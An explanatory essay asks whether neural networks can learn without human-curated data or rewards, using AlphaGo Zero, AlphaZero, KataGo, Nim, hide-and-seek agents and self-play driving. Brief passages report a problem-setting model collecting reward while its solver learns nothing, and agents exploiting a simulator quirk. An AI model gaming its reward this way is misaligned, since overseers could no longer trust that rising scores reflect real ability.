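# Can gradient descent learn rich structure without human-curated data or human-specified rewards?

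## The question and the kinds of human input

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains almost every modern neural network. A network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Each training step measures the output's error, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, took 700,000 such steps in its first, three-day run, each computed from 2,048 board positions.

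This procedure doesn't determine where the examples come from or what counts as an error. People usually decide both, by picking photographs and writing captions, or by scoring answers. The question here is whether a network can acquire complex abilities when people neither choose its examples nor write its reward, the number that trial-and-error training works to increase.

The question comes from a worry that a network that learns from people may not surpass them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, note that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that even good data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, apply this concern to language models, arguing that a system that exceeded human intelligence might learn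 little from problems written by humans. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) identifies the bottleneck as the limited number and difficulty of the questions people ask. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose agents that learn predominantly from their own experience.

### Where the error signal comes from

In self-supervised learning, the data supplies the target. When a model is trained to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game, no one has to label the correct answer, because it is already in the record.

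Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games received the screen's pixels, the score and a list of joystick moves, and learned which moves raised the score.

In self-play training, a model's opponents or problems come from the model itself or from copies that learn alongside it. AlphaGo Zero began training with random moves, played both sides of every game, and learned from who won.

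These overlap a good deal. AlphaGo Zero learns by self-play, which is a form of reinforcement learning, yet each weight update looks like ordinary supervised learning. The network predicts a winner and a move, and gradient descent shrinks the gap between those predictions and what the game and a look-ahead search produced. Rothschild (2026) argues more generally in *The New Associationism* that the same error-driven learning underlies language models and game players, and that they differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the feedback. If that's right, it is more useful to ask where a system's feedback comes from than which school of machine learning it belongs to.

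### Six things people supply

A training run can draw on people in six ways.

- Examples: expert games, web pages, photographs, demonstrations of a task.
- Selection: the decision about which examples to keep.
- Labels: the right answers that someone attaches to the examples.
- Reward: the rule that turns behaviour into a number.
- Environment and rules: the game, simulator or code interpreter in which the learner acts, including what counts as a legal action.
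- Design of the learner: the network's architecture, the error measure, any search procedure built around the network, and the training schedule.

"No human data" normally means that the first three kinds of input are absent. AlphaGo Zero trained on no human games, so there were none to select or label, but it still relied on the other three kinds. Silver and colleagues list the Go knowledge they put in. The program was given the complete rules, the legal moves in every position, and a scoring rule that settled each game as +1 or −1. Its input was a 19 × 19 grid matching the board, and its training exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning.

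The last item on the list is easy to underrate. The same paper compares four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games, so the differences in strength come from choices people made. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, and merging two networks into one added around 600 more. People also chose the reward formula in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), where a generator is rewarded for writing programs that another model trains on. Flipping the formula's sign produced a model that did worse than one with random weights.

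So labels like "zero data" need explanation. The *Absolute Zero* system starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of human text, and it relies on a Python interpreter to check answers and on reward formulas that its designers wrote. The algorithm in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also requires a pretrained model and a reward function. A pretrained model brings in examples and their selection from an earlier run, where they are easy to forget, so it doesn't count as a seventh input. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on household, science and app-based tasks, starts from a pretrained model too. It drops human-written tasks, demonstrations and reward annotations but keeps the environments and a checking rule for each.

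### Data that people made and data that people chose

Examples and selection are separate inputs because people produce enormous amounts of data that nobody chose as teaching material. For example, the chess site Lichess publishes its games, and its archive for January to October 2023 holds about one billion of them. The archive is human-made but uncurated, since people played the games and nobody selected their moves as good lessons.

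Data becomes curated as soon as someone filters it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models only on games between players below a certain rating. A rating cut-off is a much lighter form of curation than hand-picking master games, but a human still decides what the model sees. Automatic filters count too, since somebody decided what they let through.

If a model learned well from the raw archive, that would be evidence that selection is unnecessary, but not that human play is. People on both sides of this debate conflate the two claims, and several of the later cases support only the first.

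### Two tests

How would one tell whether a network has gone beyond what people gave it? Two tests are useful, and they measure different things.

Under the first test, the learned behaviour appears in no example or instruction. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a strict version for models that learn from data: the test questions must not overlap with the training inputs. They built an artificial world of facts about fictional entities and divided the facts among simulated experts. Some test questions require the model to combine two facts when no single expert knows both. One expert might know who someone's sister is and another where she works, so the model must combine their knowledge to name the sister's employer.

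The first test is very easy for a learner without examples, because nothing it does can appear in an empty set of examples. AlphaGo Zero passes it by rediscovering standard corner sequences that professionals play. Knowledge of Go could still have reached the program through its designers, one of whom, Fan Hui, was a European champion. Its later play is better evidence, because it came to favour previously unknown corner variations, which no designer could have supplied.

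Under the second test, performance exceeds that of whoever supplied the examples. Zhang and colleagues call this "transcendence" and define it precisely. Let $f_1,\dots,f_k$ be the experts whose behaviour makes up the data, $\hat f$ the trained model, and $R$ the average reward on the test. The model passes if

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

The model has to beat the best expert, which is harder than beating the average one. A pure imitator seems at first unable to do this. If the experts contribute equally to the data, a model that copies the data perfectly has a reward equal to their average, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R(f_i)$, which can't exceed the best expert's reward.

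A model trained to copy weak players can play better than they do if it always picks their most common move. Suppose a hundred weak players face the same position, forty find the good move, and the other sixty scatter over a dozen bad ones. A model that copies the group faithfully plays the good move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. This is called low-temperature sampling, and it is in effect a majority vote.

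In practice, a model trained on human data can outperform the people who produced it, up to a point. A chess model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1300. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed its sources. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect in an artificial world where each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on data from 100 such experts answered over 80% of the queries correctly. The independence matters because real non-experts often share misconceptions, and a vote doesn't correct a mistake that the voters share.

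This means human data limits a model less strictly than the remark in the AlphaGo Zero paper suggests, though it still sets a limit. The chess results also show why one test isn't enough. A model can pass the second test by playing moves that many of its sources would have found, but playing them more reliably, and a model that does something new may do it badly.

When nobody supplied examples, the second test needs a substitute for the person who would have supplied them. Silver and colleagues used a good one, a second network of the same design trained to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training.

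### The bitter lesson and the reply

The best-known case for leaving people out is Sutton (2019), *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years, researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, then stalled, and was overtaken by methods that used more computation. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed about 20 years later, with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision discarded its hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper while human insight does not scale with it. Search and learning can make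 use of almost unlimited computation, and he wants researchers to build in only these methods, so that agents "can discover like we can". The essay does not claim that human data is dispensable, since its speech example depends on "huge training sets". Sutton has since distinguished between using more computation and doing without human input. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes him from a September 2025 interview with Patel, in which he said that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

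The reply is that such systems succeed only where people have already supplied a simulator, a score or a pretrained model. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, made the argument against AlphaGo Zero a year before Sutton's essay appeared. He treats cognition as a function of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in formats for representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have next to nothing in the first three. AlphaGo Zero had something in each, including a tree search that its programmers installed and that no amount of play had taught it. Its treatment of board symmetries was there for Go and absent from the chess version, because people knew that chess lacks those symmetries. The roboticist Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, answered Sutton within about a week and put the point more generally: the human work moves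 into network design, training sets and labels, and anyone who counts only the work that disappeared will think it has gone. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the argument its current form. Self-play worked in Go because the rules are a perfect judge of who won, and what AI now lacks is trustworthy reward, more than text. (Two other objections, that this kind of learning needs far too much data and that its symbols have no contact with the world, are separate from this one.)

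Both camps are partly right about the history. Marcus points out that the Atari system had no built-in rules and no tree search, so those inputs are not always necessary. He suspects that the same system would have failed at Go, though he had no experiment to show it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which planned its moves with a learned model of the game and matched the program that was given the rules. That is evidence against treating the rules as a fixed requirement. However, MuZero still used tree search and learned from games that had a definite result.

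The two sides disagree, then, about how much human effort the remaining inputs take and how many abilities they cover. The rules of Go are short, people wrote them long ago for other reasons, and they decide every game. If most useful abilities could be judged with so little effort, Sutton's view would be clearly stronger, whatever one thinks of the phrase "blank slate". But *Proof-Carrying Cognition* names science, strategy, law and medicine as fields where people can no longer reliably grade work that is better than their own. Even a reliable judge may not be enough once the model also sets the problems. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) predicts that self-play in Go and chess will reach superhuman strength given enough computation, but shows that when one model sets problems for another, a capable enough setter can collect its reward while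 the solver learns nothing useful.

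## Board games learned from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero improves because its tree search finds better moves than its neural network does alone, and gradient descent trains the network to match the search.

The weaker part is a neural network. It takes a board position and returns a probability for every move, plus a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. The input is 17 grids. Sixteen mark each side's stones now and at the seven previous moves, and the last shows whose turn it is. The network needs the history because Go forbids certain repetitions, which can't be detected from the current position alone.

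The stronger part is Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations. During training it ran 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation follows moves down a tree of continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good predicted results so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average result of every move on the way there. At the end, the search turns its visit counts into probabilities. If $N_a$ is the number of simulations that tried move $a$, then

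$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N_b^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how far the most-visited moves dominate. According to Silver and colleagues, these probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own, which makes sense, since the search has looked at what happens next and the network has only looked at the board.

The network starts with random weights. It plays both sides of a game, running a new search at every turn. The game ends when both players pass, when one side's chances of winning drop below a resignation threshold, or when the game runs too long. The program scores the game, which gives every position two training targets, the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its predictions move closer to both. The updated network guides the next round of searches, which become stronger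 and produce better targets.

### The loss, worked through for one position

The error that gradient descent reduces, called the loss, is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

- $z$ is the actual result for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's prediction of it.
- $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list of search probabilities, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the network's own list. The middle term is smallest when the two lists match.
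- $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. The last term penalises large weights, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily.

Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The network gives the moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and predicts a result of 0.1, a nearly even game. The search spends 320 of its 1,600 simulations on A, 1,120 on B and 160 on C, so with $\tau = 1$ its probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The player to move goes on to win, so $z = 1$. The first two terms are then

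$$(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81, \qquad -(0.2\ln 0.5 + 0.7\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.2) \approx 1.14,$$

and the loss is about 1.95 before the penalty on weights.

A network like this one computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to those scores is $\mathbf{p} - \boldsymbol{\pi}$, or 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. Gradient descent moves the scores against the slope, so B's score rises and the other two fall. After one exaggerated step, the network might give the moves probabilities of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19 and predict a result of 0.2, lowering the loss to about 1.68. The loss can't reach zero here because the search spread its probability over three moves, so the middle term would still be 0.80 if the network matched the search's probabilities exactly.

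The result of one game is a noisy label, since the winner may have been losing until the opponent blundered. Training on many games averages out this noise. If players win seven out of ten games from positions like this one, the squared error is smallest at $v = 0.4$, their average result when a win counts as $1$ and a loss as $-1$.

The search probabilities avoid much of this noise because they provide a separate correction for every move. In his introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, in which a roboticist explains how he rebuilt AlphaGo, Patel contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning on language models. There, a single score for the answer is spread across more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), with little to indicate which of them mattered.

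### Results against earlier versions

According to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*, the original AlphaGo learned first from 30 million moves by expert players and then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero skipped the first stage and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days (a figure also given in Discover Magazine's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*). After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's specialised chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

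In a second run, AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a newer network design, and design changes alone were worth hundreds of Elo points. A cleaner comparison is with the network of the same design that was trained to imitate experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero but lost to it. Predicting expert moves is therefore a different skill from playing Go well, since a network that imitates people lowers its loss by reproducing their mistakes.

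But that comparison is between pure imitation and self-play, so it doesn't test a program that imitates first and then plays itself, as earlier versions of AlphaGo did. The match against Master comes closer to that test, and both programs ran on four chips. Silver and Hassabis note, though, that earlier versions used some hand-engineered features, so the human games weren't the only difference. The results establish that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go, but the evidence that they were harmful is weaker.

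### What it learned, and in what order

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of Go: which groups of stones can survive, how stones exert influence at a distance, and how to enclose territory. A game from hour 70 involved several battles at once and ended in a half-point win.

The program's learning is easiest to trace in the corners of the board, because professionals have studied corner play for centuries and named its standard sequences, called joseki. Silver and colleagues tracked when each joseki appeared in self-play and how often. At 10 hours the program favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a joseki that is also common among professionals. It later switched to a new variation of that joseki.

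Self-play rediscovered human ideas in chess as well. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, for concepts that human players use. They could predict many of these concepts accurately from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game and its loss did not encourage human-like play. Many of the concepts became predictable around when the network's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. Some human chess knowledge therefore seems learnable through enough play, without human examples.

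### From Go to chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well. A pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, and the rules stay the same when the board is rotated. Chess has neither property. Pawns move in only one direction, castling differs between the two sides, and a queen can act across the whole board. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, also lets players return captured pieces to play. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about $10^{71}$ for shogi and $10^{47}$ for chess.

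*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same settings. The team trained a separate network for each game, always from random weights. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not use board symmetries, and it predicted an expected result so that it could handle draws. AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate training games only after it had beaten the current best one in at least 55% of test games, whereas AlphaZero updated a single network continuously. The team adjusted only the amount of random exploration for each game, scaling it to the typical number of legal moves.

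| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times are short because 5,000 chips generated the games. Training took far more games than any person could play in a lifetime.

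Stockfish and Elmo, then the leading programs in chess and shogi, relied on evaluation rules that people had built and refined over many years. Both searched far faster than AlphaZero. In chess, Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000, so AlphaZero had to be much more selective about which ones it searched. During self-play, AlphaZero found and frequently played each of the 12 most popular human chess openings.

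MuZero removed another input by replacing the rules in the search with a learned model of the game. AlphaZero's search had used the exact rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero's actual games still used the rules to determine which moves were legal and who had won.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

A program that beats every human at chess might have learned concepts that people lack, or it might only calculate more. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to separate these explanations by extracting concepts from the network and teaching them to people, who would have to use them without its computing power.

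They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Suppose the search prefers one line of play to another. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ its activity at the same step of the rejected one. The method looks for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

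The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the alternative at every step up to the final one, $T$. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ keeps the vector sparse, so that it represents one idea where possible. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. This stage uses no human labels.

Most of the vectors found this way are useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept, trained it on example positions, and checked whether it then chose the right move in new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates, according to Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The second filter kept only concepts that the network's activity on its own games described better than its activity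 on human games did, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. In one typical position, most players would continue attacking the enemy king by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board.

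The preprint gives the share of puzzles on which each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 12 or 16 puzzles per round. Together they got 13 of 52 right before the lesson and 24 of 52 after, and the fourth player got only one more right. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. "Correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero, so a player who had simply picked up its tendency to regroup slowly would also score better. One grandmaster got a puzzle right before the lesson and missed one on the same concept afterwards.

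The test of novelty also has a weakness. It measures human games by the activity they produce in AlphaZero's network, which learned entirely from AlphaZero's games and so might well represent its own style in more detail than human play. The players' comments help somewhat, because they knew the existing theory about as well as anyone alive and described some of the ideas as new or "not natural". The study is decent evidence that self-play produced chess ideas that strong players could understand and hadn't been using, but it is much too small to show how many.

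### A hole in superhuman Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaGo Zero. Jang says it cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, and that the whole project now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. KataGo plays at a superhuman level, but people can beat it with a trick.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to play against KataGo. The adversary's best strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it. This strategy still worked when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, thousands of times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without computer assistance.

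Self-play can leave such a gap because both players use the same network. If the network fails to detect a danger, neither player exploits it and no game is lost to it. Gradient descent then has no error to reduce, so millions more games of the same kind may not help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. The developer then added positions from this attack and another, but a further adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. These win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the training probably narrowed the range of attacks that work. The positions involved are easy for a human player to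 handle correctly.

After the repair, KataGo is also no longer an example of learning without human-curated data. Machines played the attacking games, but people noticed the problem and chose positions from those games for training, which counts as curation by the definition used here.

### Why Nim is harder than Go

Nim is a far simpler game. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), an AlphaZero-style program learned Nim on small boards but couldn't handle ten or more heaps, although Zhou and Riis would have expected it to handle more than fifty.

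People have known the winning strategy since 1901. Write each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move is losing, and otherwise that player can win by making every column even. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
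| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones in column | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd, so the player to move can win, and does so by removing the entire heap of nine.

This strategy depends on parity, whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. Half a Go board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but Zhou and Riis point out that a partial view of a Nim position gives none. If one heap is hidden, exactly one size of that heap would make the position a loss, whatever the sizes of the others. A network can't start with a rough guess and refine it, because no rough guess beats chance.

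That breaks the training loop. On a large board, the search can't reach the end of the game, so it relies on the network's predictions, which are no better than random. The search then returns poor targets, and the network learns nothing useful from them. Early self-play also produces many wrong labels, which make this worse. In earlier work by the same researchers, a modest share of wrong labels was enough to reduce accuracy on parity to chance. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

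The program's failure at Nim counts only partly against learning without human data. Networks also struggle to learn parity from correctly labelled examples, so training on expert games of Nim might not have helped. One specialised design, PonderNet, has learned parity almost perfectly, though it didn't generalise to inputs longer than those it had trained on. The problem is mainly what this kind of network can learn from examples, whoever produces them. Still, a person can explain the strategy in two sentences, and an AlphaZero-style program has no way to take in that explanation.

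Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, which wins its games, from an expert, which has mastered the game's positions in general. KataGo is a champion but not an expert, and the ring attack works by steering it into positions it hasn't mastered.

### The inputs that remained

In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues give a short list of the game knowledge the program received, most of which is the rules. They shaped the network's inputs and outputs to fit the board and the ways pieces move, included facts such as castling rights and repeated positions, and declared chess and shogi games drawn if they ran too long. They left out all of Stockfish's handcrafted knowledge, such as piece values and king safety.

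Because a program can run the rules of a board game, they gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator as well as a definition of legal play. Before every training move, it could try 800 continuations and compute exactly which position each move led to. The rules fit on a page, and the network learned almost everything else through computation on them. A robot or a doctor has no comparable simulator. MuZero shows that a program can learn its own simulator for look-ahead, but it did so by playing huge numbers of real games in which the rules never varied.

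The designers also supplied the search, which provides half of the training signal.

Even the win condition, seemingly the least demanding input, took some work, because people had to turn the judgement of who won into a calculation before self-play began. Human Go players usually stop while parts of the board are still unresolved. They agree that the game is over and on which stones are dead, and if they disagree, they play on. As Jang explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a program can't easily settle a game by consensus, so Go programs train under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are designed to be unambiguous.

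## Agents that compete in simulated worlds

The rules of Go fully define the game, but a simulated physical world only approximates a real one, and its designers have to decide what it contains and how things in it move. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI built such a world. They had agents play hide-and-seek in it to test whether competition could teach them to use tools without any direct reward for tool use.

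### The arena and the reward

Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly generated walls. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Agents received the positions and speeds of objects as numbers, but only for objects in front of them and in plain view.

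Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earned any reward during that period. After that, each hider received +1 at every step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. Agents earned no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

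The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. One network, the policy, gives a probability for each action, and a second, the critic, predicts future reward. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the difference, $\hat A$, is positive, and training makes the action more probable. PPO limits how far one update can go by maximising

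$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, the update gains nothing by raising it past 0.12. AlphaGo Zero had a search to suggest better moves, whereas these agents could only learn from what they happened to try.

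Every agent on both teams used a copy of the same policy network. During training, the critic saw the entire arena, including what the agents couldn't see. When the critic saw only what the agents saw, training with the same computing budget never got past the third of the strategies described below.

### Six strategies in sequence

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build a shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and climb in. Within 10 million more games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

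Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box, and riding it to the shelter, which the researchers call box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every box as well before building the shelter.

The reward rule stayed the same, but each successful strategy changed what an agent had to do to earn the reward. While the hiders were in the open, a seeker gained little by climbing a ramp. Once the hiders had shelters, a seeker that only chased lost a point at nearly every step, so a lucky climb produced a large positive $\hat A$ and training reinforced it. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that competing agents create for one another.

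A fixed opponent does not provide such a series. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that trained only against one fixed opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost 14.3 to 0.7 against an agent that had also trained by self-play.

The hiders also learned to work together. Each often carried its own box to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

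The standard run needed 132 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence (somewhat more than the sum of the rounded figures above). That is 27 times as many games as AlphaGo Zero played in three days, although AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before every move. Baker and colleagues think their agents needed so many games because the reward is only indirectly connected to behaviour such as building.

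### How much the arena suggested

Nobody showed the agents a shelter or rewarded them for building one, but people did supply lockable boxes, ramps and a head start for the hiders. Without these, the agents would have had little to discover. Removing the walls cut the number of strategies from six to four. With no walls and one agent on each side, only two remained, and the hiders ran around using boxes as portable shields. Even a small choice, such as whether a lock belonged to a team or to a single agent, greatly changed how much experience the agents needed.

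Box surfing is further from what the designers intended, but it depends on an oddity of the simulator. The move action pushes an agent even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it can drag the box along underneath itself.

The best example of an unplanned but legal strategy comes from a variant of the game with food. The seekers earned points for collecting pellets, and the hiders lost as many points. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

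### Curiosity and the transfer tests

Baker and colleagues compared competition with an intrinsic reward, which gave an agent $0.1/\sqrt{N(S)}$ for reaching a situation $S$ it had visited $N(S)$ times. When $S$ included only the boxes' positions, agents moved the boxes a lot. When it also included rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less because they had many other ways to reach new situations. The counting method therefore needed a person to decide which features mattered, while self-play needed a person to choose the game but not the features. The comparison also measured how far agents and boxes moved, which suits a game won by moving boxes.

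To test whether the skills carried over, the researchers trained the agents further on each of five new tasks in the same kind of world. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than both the curiosity-trained agents and untrained networks on three tasks: finding and locking a box and then returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting boxes that had gone out of sight.

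The fifth result counts most against the claim that the agents had learned to build. Hiders had practised something close to building a shelter around a cylinder in millions of games, yet the agents learned this task slightly more slowly than a network that started with random weights, and ended up no better. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse. The agents did learn something general other than construction, since their memory for places improved over the six stages.

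### GIGAFLOW

Driving is a harder case for self-play because it isn't zero-sum. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of the method's successes are in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, while drivers can all do well or all end up stuck. Competition also provides less of a curriculum, since drivers often become easier to share a road with as they improve.

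In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained agents in varied traffic. One network with six million parameters controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in GIGAFLOW, their simulator at Apple, with up to 150 of these agents in each world. Each agent has its own reward weights, hidden from the others, so some drive cautiously, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

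The agents started at random places on eight synthetic maps and had to reach random destinations. They also learned by PPO. Because most driving is uneventful, the program discarded up to 80% of the experience and kept the moments when an action turned out notably better or worse than the critic predicted. This filter is a mild form of selection, but it doesn't rely on any judgement about what good driving is.

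A full run covered 1.6 billion km, equal to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which works out to under $8,000 for the run.

### The reward, term by term

The reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic has eight terms. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a similar system at the University of Tartu and published their own version of the formulas in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. In the table, $C$ is a weight that varies between agents and $v$ is speed in metres per second.

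| Term in GIGAFLOW | Version by Sisask and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal | +0.25 for each waypoint |
| Avoid collisions | $-C(1+0.1v)$ for hitting a vehicle or the road edge, $C$ up to 1 |
| Keep to the lane centre | A small reward at each step, highest at the agent's preferred position |
| Align with the lane | A small reward at each step, or a penalty for facing the wrong way |
| Stop at red lights | $-C$ for crossing a red line, $C$ up to 1 |
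| Stop at stop signs | None |
| Limit acceleration | $-C$ at each step above 3 m/s², $C$ up to 0.01 |
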